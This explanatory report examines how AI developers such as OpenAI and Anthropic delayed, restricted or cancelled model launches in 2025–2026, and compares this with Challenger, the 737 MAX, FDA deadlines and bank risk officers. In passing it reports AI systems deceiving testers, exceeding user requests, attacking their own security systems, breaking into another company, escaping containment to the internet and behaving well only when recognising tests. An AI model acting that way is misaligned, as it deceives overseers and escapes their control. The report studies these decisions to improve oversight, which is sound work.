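Altman announced both delays, but it isn't public whether the extra tests were his idea or someone else requested them. OpenAI was giving the model away, so a three-week delay cost it little revenue and commercial managers had little reason to object.

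### OpenAI shelves "adult mode"

Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had proved their age, starting in December. OpenAI moved the launch to early 2026, postponed it again at the beginning of March, and shelved it later that month without setting a new date.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's outside advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the feature in January, and that the company's age-estimation software had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The *Financial Times* reported that both staff and investors had concerns. When OpenAI postponed the feature in early March, it said only that it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users.

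All of these reasons may have played a part, and none of the reports establishes whose objection was decisive. The advisers could not have stopped the launch alone. Some investors were also uneasy, so part of the commercial side may have wanted the same outcome, which makes this a poor example of safety concerns overriding commercial interests. The *Journal* had also reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed a senior policy executive who opposed the feature. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

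### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair security flaws in their own software before attackers found them. There was no public launch date, so the restricted release was not a delay.

When Anthropic announced the model, it said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Executives therefore chose to hold the model back when their written rules would have let them sell it more widely. No public record shows who first argued for this or whether anyone argued against it.

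In June Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, called that launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This suggests that product managers don't always want the fastest or fullest release. But the only evidence about the decision comes from Anthropic itself, which also got a good deal of admiring publicity from the restriction.

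### The slowing of Astra and the two training pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. A few days earlier, at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI had also told the White House about the delay, and an official there said it had done so voluntarily.

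OpenAI stopped some of its largest training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company was also moving resources towards safety. The main pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August under new security requirements, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

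Astra never had a public release date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay exactly. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that a spokesperson would only put it at "a certain number of weeks". It also isn't public who first proposed the slowdown or who approved it.

Forlini also reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for Dali Rajic, its new chief revenue officer. Yet OpenAI launched Astra with its most advanced hacking features restricted to a small group of testers, including the US government, and warned other customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. There is no report that Rajic objected. The restriction is stronger evidence of restraint than a delay to something that earned no revenue, because it held back the features Rajic had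 most reason to sell.

The effect of the delay is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, where a model could attack the security systems around it instead of doing its assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't give Astra's own results from before the pause, so the improvement over Sol may have come mostly from work done before then.

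A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September, eight days into the pause, it published the guidelines that let senior reviewers veto a training run, so the pause isn't evidence that those vetoes work. Someone at OpenAI already had the authority to stop its most important research for eleven days, but the company hasn't said who.

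### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a launch for safety. According to Gangwar, the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, the day before the DevDay conference, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day.

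Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had been too deceptive in tests and had been willing to go beyond what users asked without checking back, Ray reported. Jain added that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

Jain's public statement is good evidence of the company's reasons, but it doesn't settle who held the power. She may have refused to approve the model, advised against it and persuaded Altman, or explained a decision that the research leaders had already made because they disliked the model too. OpenAI's published rules leave the final decision with the chief executive, so Altman probably at least accepted the outcome. There is no sign that the board intervened.

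The delay came at an awkward time, just before developers were due to gather in San Francisco, but OpenAI had other things to show them and had released three models that month. Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places it in the context of a broader push within the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up.

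### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Three days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It also reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They addressed it to the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council.

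OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't say what the researchers had shared or which policy they had broken.

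Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

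Outsiders can't tell which account is right because neither side has published the messages that would settle it. OpenAI has an interest in keeping some information confidential, since a description of how its monitoring works could help someone evade it, and working on safety doesn't entitle an employee to share whatever he likes. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with an evaluator could also give confidentiality as its reason.

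Nobody has connected the dismissals with an objection to a particular launch, so they were not an override, but they could still affect later launches. Suppose an OpenAI employee finds a worrying test result a week before a release and wonders whether to mention it to METR. She knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about sharing information, but not where they crossed the line. Keeping quiet is safest for her career, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

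The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak and work as they used to. The researchers have left OpenAI and are in a dispute with it, so their account is weak evidence of how many people there feel that way. Whatever the truth about the three, OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling its staff exactly what they may discuss with an outside evaluator. Clear rules matter more now that the company has promised to let outside assessors work inside it, because the assessors will depend on employees being willing to answer their questions.

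### Did commercial managers overrule a veto?

The table puts launches that went ahead first, then those that the company delayed, restricted or abandoned.

| Case | Planned date | Who objected | Who decided | Outcome | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Not public | Nobody beforehand, since reviewers were not asked | Someone at Microsoft | Test went ahead | Sworn testimony and Microsoft's admission |
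| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | 6 November | Murati, to skipping the review | Murati sent it for review | Reviewed and launched | Sworn testimony, with one first-hand witness |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 13 May | Safety staff, about the lack of time | Not public | Launched on time | Anonymous reports, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 25 April | Expert testers | Not public | Launched, then withdrawn | OpenAI's statement |
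| GPT-5.2, 2025 | December | Some employees, about quality | Executives | Launched on 11 December | Anonymous reports |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | Mid-July | Not public | Altman announced it | Released on 5 August | OpenAI's statements |
| Adult mode | December 2025, then early 2026 | Advisers, staff and investors | Not public | Shelved in March 2026 | Anonymous reports and OpenAI's statements |
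| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Selected organisations only | Anthropic's statements |
| Astra, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Released some weeks late, with restrictions | OpenAI's statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | October | Safety systems staff, apparently | Not public | Cancelled | OpenAI's statement |

There is no good evidence that a commercial team overruled a binding safety veto in any of these cases, and in most of them there was no such veto. The testers who disliked the flattering update could only give advice, and the people who rushed to finish testing GPT-4o approved it.

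OpenAI's flattering update comes closest to a case of commercial managers overruling reviewers. OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of popularity than to the judgement of people whose job was to notice strange behaviour, and popularity matters most to the managers responsible for growth. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether those managers made the decision or whether research and safety leaders agreed with them.

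The decision to release GPT-5.2 is better described as the chief executive choosing speed. Altman declared the emergency himself, and the executives who refused to wait were following the priority he had set. The 2024 GPT-4o launch looks similar if the anonymous accounts are right, although nobody has shown that he personally insisted on the date. In Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo, Altman was trying to avoid a review before the reviewers had reached any conclusion. The Indian test differs because a business partner skipped the review.

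Barring the head of sales from release decisions would probably not have changed any of these outcomes, except perhaps with the flattering update. The chief executive, who answers for both revenue and safety, appears most often in the accounts. McCauley drew a similar lesson in court, calling it "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive when the public good was at stake. She wanted stronger government regulation.

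The same chief executive also led OpenAI when it postponed the open-weight model, slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1, so leaving the decision with him has produced both haste and caution. OpenAI was more cautious in the second half of 2026 than in 2024, and any of four changes could explain this: its models had become much more dangerous, its agents had broken into another company, researchers were resigning in public, and California law now required it to follow its published framework.

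Several of the delays came only after something had gone wrong. The August training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the September pause followed another containment failure. GPT-6.1 failed its tests while the industry was under scrutiny for incidents like these. The open-weight model and Mythos are more encouraging, because in both cases the company held its model back before it had caused any known harm outside the company. Neither decision is a hard test, though, because the open-weight model was a free product and Anthropic could still work with selected customers on Mythos.

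### Decisions that never become public

A safety reviewer who persuades a research lead to repair a model two months before launch can prevent a bad release without anyone outside the company knowing. Even a cancelled launch can stay secret if the company has not announced the date. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 only after a newspaper had reported it.

Companies can also hide decisions to override objections. Microsoft took about a year and a half to acknowledge that it had tested GPT-4 without a review, and did so after a former OpenAI employee had talked to the press. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo became public because a billionaire sued and the court made former executives testify under oath. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not faced a comparable trial over their releases, so the lack of similar stories about them is weak evidence that they have had fewer disputes.

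The known cases may also make developers look more careful than they are. For example, a company might delay ten launches for safety and override ten other objections. If it announced six of the delays because they reflected well on it, and journalists discovered two of the overrides, delays would make up three-quarters of the known cases but only half of all cases. The known cases could also make a company look less careful than it is, if its reviewers settle most problems quietly and its former employees talk only about the disputes.

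Formal safety bodies are hard to judge for the same reason. OpenAI's safety committee twice requested a delay, and knowing which models were involved and what the managers did next could reveal more about the committee's real authority than its written powers do.

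## What other industries show about deadlines and overruled objections

AI developers rarely have to disclose who objected to a launch. But when a spacecraft or an airliner is lost, investigators can read the internal messages and question the people who wrote them. Drug regulators and banks have made so many decisions that researchers can count the results. These records help explain why reviewers fail to stop a launch. A reviewer may have no power to stop it, may not know enough, or may be unwilling to object.

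### The night before Challenger's launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, after crosswinds had forced it to call off an attempt the day before. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The shuttle's solid rocket boosters, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol, had rubber O-rings in their joints to hold in hot gas. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

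In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching if the O-rings would be colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. NASA's booster managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

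Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

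Hardy had said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a binding veto. Thiokol's managers, who were responsible for keeping NASA's business, withdrew the company's refusal, so NASA never had to override it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the managers had gone against their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer".

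The engineers also lost because the burden of proof had shifted to them. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that his team tried that night to prove the boosters would fail, and "we were unable to do that". When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly couldn't. Someone else pointed out that hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause.

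In NASA's flight records, all four flights launched below 66°F had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of the roughly 20 launched at 66°F or above. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, and the pattern is hard to see without the others. They had enough data to make a stronger case but only a few hours to prepare it.

The people with the final say knew even less. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction on the joint for six flights in a row, and neither the launch director nor the two senior officials above Mulloy's project had heard of it. Late that night he telephoned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, about rough seas that might delay the recovery of the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his own level. The Presidential Commission noted, in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", that nobody had invited a safety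 representative to the conference with Thiokol. The launch director, who had the authority to stop the launch, later testified that he would not have launched if he had known, though that is easy to say after an accident.

### How departures from the rules become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came, over several years, to accept O-ring damage that the designers had never intended to allow. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring, studied it, decided that the joint still had a safe margin and approved the next flight. When the shuttle returned safely, they treated that amount of damage as normal. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before it, and Vaughan doubted that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

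Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", a failure of communication between the layers of an organisation. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her view that it made the problem worse. A warning can disappear without anyone hiding it, as each manager shortens a report for the next.

Her explanation and the commission's lead to different remedies. If managers overruled sound engineering advice to please a customer, giving the engineers a veto would have helped. But the engineers had also approved earlier flights, and Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he had been comfortable flying under conditions the shuttle had already experienced. A veto might therefore have stopped the launch on 28 January but none of the earlier flights that made the damage seem normal. Both explanations can be right, because years of accepted damage left the engineers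 with a weak argument on the night when customer pressure was strongest.

An AI developer could go through the same process. If it releases a model that exceeds its instructions slightly more often than the company's limit allows, and nobody gets hurt, the next model's developers can point to that release as evidence that the limit is too strict. A company can guard against this by making every exception expire after one model, so that someone has to argue for it again.

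### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

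After the Columbia shuttle accident, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff attended the important meetings but were largely silent. They depended on the managers they were supposed to check, because the shuttle programme paid for their work and decided how much of it to buy. They also lacked the means to do detailed analysis of their own, so even a safety officer brave enough to object would usually have faced people with more data.

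The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, paid directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could waive a technical standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. These powers go further than a veto in the final week, because programme managers would no longer be able to waive an inconvenient requirement or keep a problem out of the review by classing it as maintenance.

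The recommendation drew on organisations that already separated technical decisions from budgets. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported a 2.9% failure rate for the launches it verified, against 14.6% for commercial launches. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures came from the corporation's own briefing and the military launches may have differed in other ways, such as rocket type and spending per launch.

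NASA first gave the authority to individual experts, whom it called technical warrant holders and paid from a central fund. They could take a dispute with a programme manager to headquarters. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of the recommendation, according to a status report published by SpaceRef. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began moving the authority into its existing engineering departments. This brought the experts closer to the work, but also closer to the people whose work they had to judge. By 2017 NASA was reviewing whether the arrangement still did what the Columbia investigators had wanted (NASA, 2018).

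### An override on the record

In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam on parts of the fuel tank called ice-frost ramps. NASA's engineers had classified this hazard as likely to destroy a shuttle at some point in about 100 flights. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, thought the classification was wrong and decided to launch. O'Connor and Scolese wrote on the official certificate that they opposed the launch but would not appeal (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

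Both accepted Griffin's decision because they thought the danger was to the shuttle more than to its crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. O'Connor thought the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself, but he thought the head of the agency could accept it. Griffin also had a deadline, because he wanted to finish building the station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. He said openly that he was taking a risk with the programme to meet it. Discovery landed safely on 17 July.

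This is close to the recorded override that Rosenbacke and colleagues want at AI companies. A named person took responsibility, the objections were in writing before the launch, and reporters could question all three men about them. The safe landing is poor evidence that Griffin was right, because even a launch with a one-in-ten chance of disaster usually ends well. But the procedure made everyone say exactly what they were risking. It also helped that NASA had a fallback for the crew, although a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps.

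Good procedures did not last everywhere at NASA. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed test, and the capsule was temporarily not fully controllable. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises the investigation NASA published in February 2026. One staff member said arguing against the majority was like "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

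Commercial pressure at NASA was unusual because the agency was the customer. It wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged in a NASA statement that this aim had influenced engineering decisions. The inspector general's report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, found that the agency had accepted unrealistic schedules from Boeing. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Teams that always seem about to launch have little time for a problem that may take a year to understand.

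The doubters did win the most important argument, and NASA sent Starliner home empty and brought the astronauts back later in another company's capsule. During Starliner's return, another thruster failed, leaving only one working for that direction of movement. The Space Review reported that a crew aboard would have died if the last thruster had failed too. The capsule landed safely, so people who judged the decision to send it back empty only by its outcome might have called it an unnecessary delay.

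### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

At Boeing, some reviewers worked for both the manufacturer and the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved Boeing employees check parts of a new aircraft on its behalf because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines if Southwest's pilots needed it. New software on the MAX, called MCAS, could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and caused both planes to crash. Shareholders later sued Boeing's directors over the crashes.

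The US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule. In 2013 employees worried that regulators would demand more training if Boeing described MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software, as a new function, so they decided to present it outside the company as part of an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. The committee also found several cases of such representatives not passing important safety information to the agency.

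Fear explains part of this. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the aircraft's certification in 2019 also found signs of undue pressure on these employees and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied on information from people who had reasons to keep quiet.

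After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It had the power to ground the fleet, but its managers judged that pilots could handle the fault while Boeing worked on the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The House committee also described a case in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists. The specialists thought debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables and wanted Boeing to change the design, but the managers sided with Boeing. The cables played no part in either crash, so nobody knows whether the specialists were right. The case does show that managers can overrule reviewers even when a regulator makes the decision.

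In 2020 Congress made it illegal for companies to interfere with these representatives and required the FAA to approve each one. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had changed how the representatives were managed but that they could still face retaliation. The outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit would be in a better position, as long as their pay and their next job don't depend on the developer.

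### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to approve a medicine, so it is a useful test of whether a binding veto protects reviewers from a deadline. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees to hire more staff, and in return it has agreed to finish most reviews on time. The original target was 12 months for a standard drug, later shortened to ten, and six months for a priority drug. The FDA has to give an answer by the deadline, but the answer can be a refusal or a request for more evidence.

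In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared new drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. After the deadline system began, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved just before their deadline had more problems afterwards.

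| Later problem | Odds ratio in the original article | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If the FDA withdrew 2% of drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for those approved just before the deadline. The confidence interval would allow anything from 2.6% to 36%. Withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can change the result substantially. The ratio also does not show that the approvals caused five times as many withdrawals.

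FDA staff told the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. The journal published a correction in July 2008. The researchers maintained that their main result still held, but the original figures are best treated as rough.

Another weakness of the comparison is that reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend the whole period on difficult ones, which would be more likely to cause safety problems regardless of when the FDA approved them. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had interfered with discussion late in the review. That supports the idea that reviewers were rushed, but the difficulty of the drugs could still explain the pattern.

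If the effect is real, reviewers with full authority still made worse decisions when their time ran out. A safety officer at an AI company could have the same difficulty if she were free to veto a release but had only a few days to find a reason. Deadlines also did some good, because FDA reviews had often taken more than two years while patients waited for drugs they needed.

### Risk officers in the banking crisis

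Banks are a more direct comparison, because many already had an in-house chief risk officer before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, usually in the second of the three lines of defence. Some of these officers were powerful executives, while others had little influence.

Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) compared risk management at about 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher on their index if it had a chief risk officer, made that person a senior executive and paid them well compared with the chief executive. The index also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5%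 of trading days.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had higher returns on equity during the crisis, and their shares lost less, than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, made little difference or were associated with worse results. Shareholders had often wanted banks to take more risk before the crisis, so a board that served them well could have encouraged it.

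These results favour an independent risk officer, but they do not prove that independence made the banks safer. A cautious chief executive is more likely to hire a strong risk officer, pay her well and let her speak to the board. Such a chief executive is also more likely to avoid risky mortgages, with or without her. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found evidence in *This Time Is the Same* (2012) that such differences between banks last, since banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by following the same banks over time. But a bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk department and reduce its lending in the same year, which would still make the department look more effective than it was.

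Both studies also measured results mainly for the banks and their shareholders, but a failing bank can cost taxpayers and borrowers far more than it costs its owners.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, shows what can happen when managers can override a risk limit. Its bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, reported in 2010 that Lehman had exceeded its own limits and then raised the main one from $2.3 billion to $4 billion in about a year. It had also left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests, and in 2007 it moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to another job. Lehman's managers had the information, but nobody below them had the authority to hold them to the limit. Valukas concluded that the courts would probably treat these decisions as business judgements, however bad they turned out to be.

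### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Accident reports give a biased sample because investigators study the launches that ended in disaster. NASA and Boeing may have overruled dozens of mistaken objections that few people ever heard about. The Challenger and 737 MAX inquiries can therefore show how a sound objection fails, but not how often overruling an objection is a mistake. The drug and bank studies avoid this problem by including decisions that went well.

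AI reviewers also have less direct evidence than Thiokol's engineers, who could examine the O-rings from returned boosters, or drug reviewers, who can compare patients who took a medicine with others who didn't. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Many AI reviewers will therefore probably struggle, as Boisjoly did, to put a number on their concerns. In the invented case of the 1 October launch, reviewers who had to prove the head of sales wrong by the next day would probably fail, even if they were right.

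Making the research team prove that the model is safe would avoid that, but if the proof had to be absolute, the company would never release anything. Rockets and medicines carry known risks too, but their engineers and regulators have had decades to agree on how much evidence is enough.

AI companies also work much faster. The shuttle had flown 24 times in almost five years before Challenger's last launch, while OpenAI released three models within a month. The FDA gives its reviewers ten months for a standard drug, but SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Short cycles make some delays cheaper, because a company that skips one release will soon have another to sell, but they also speed up the process Vaughan described. NASA took years to get used to damaged O-rings, and an AI developer could make as many small exceptions by next summer.

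A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers more easily than a regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft. OpenAI started removing its flattering update three days after releasing it. An AI company can therefore be less strict about ordinary faults than an aircraft maker, though withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done, such as a break-in. The decision to withdraw can also come too late. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash but waited until after the second. A developer can reduce the risk of such a delay by writing down before launch which events will lead it to switch the model off, and who can do so without asking the head of sales.

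Regulators can ground an airliner or order a medicine off the shelves, but no one can withdraw an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model. The same is true if thieves copy the weights. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a published model can only release a better one and hope that people switch, and people who want to misuse the old model have no reason to. The case for a binding veto is therefore stronger when a company plans to publish a powerful model's weights than when it plans to offer the same model through its own service, where it can shut off access if the approval was a mistake.
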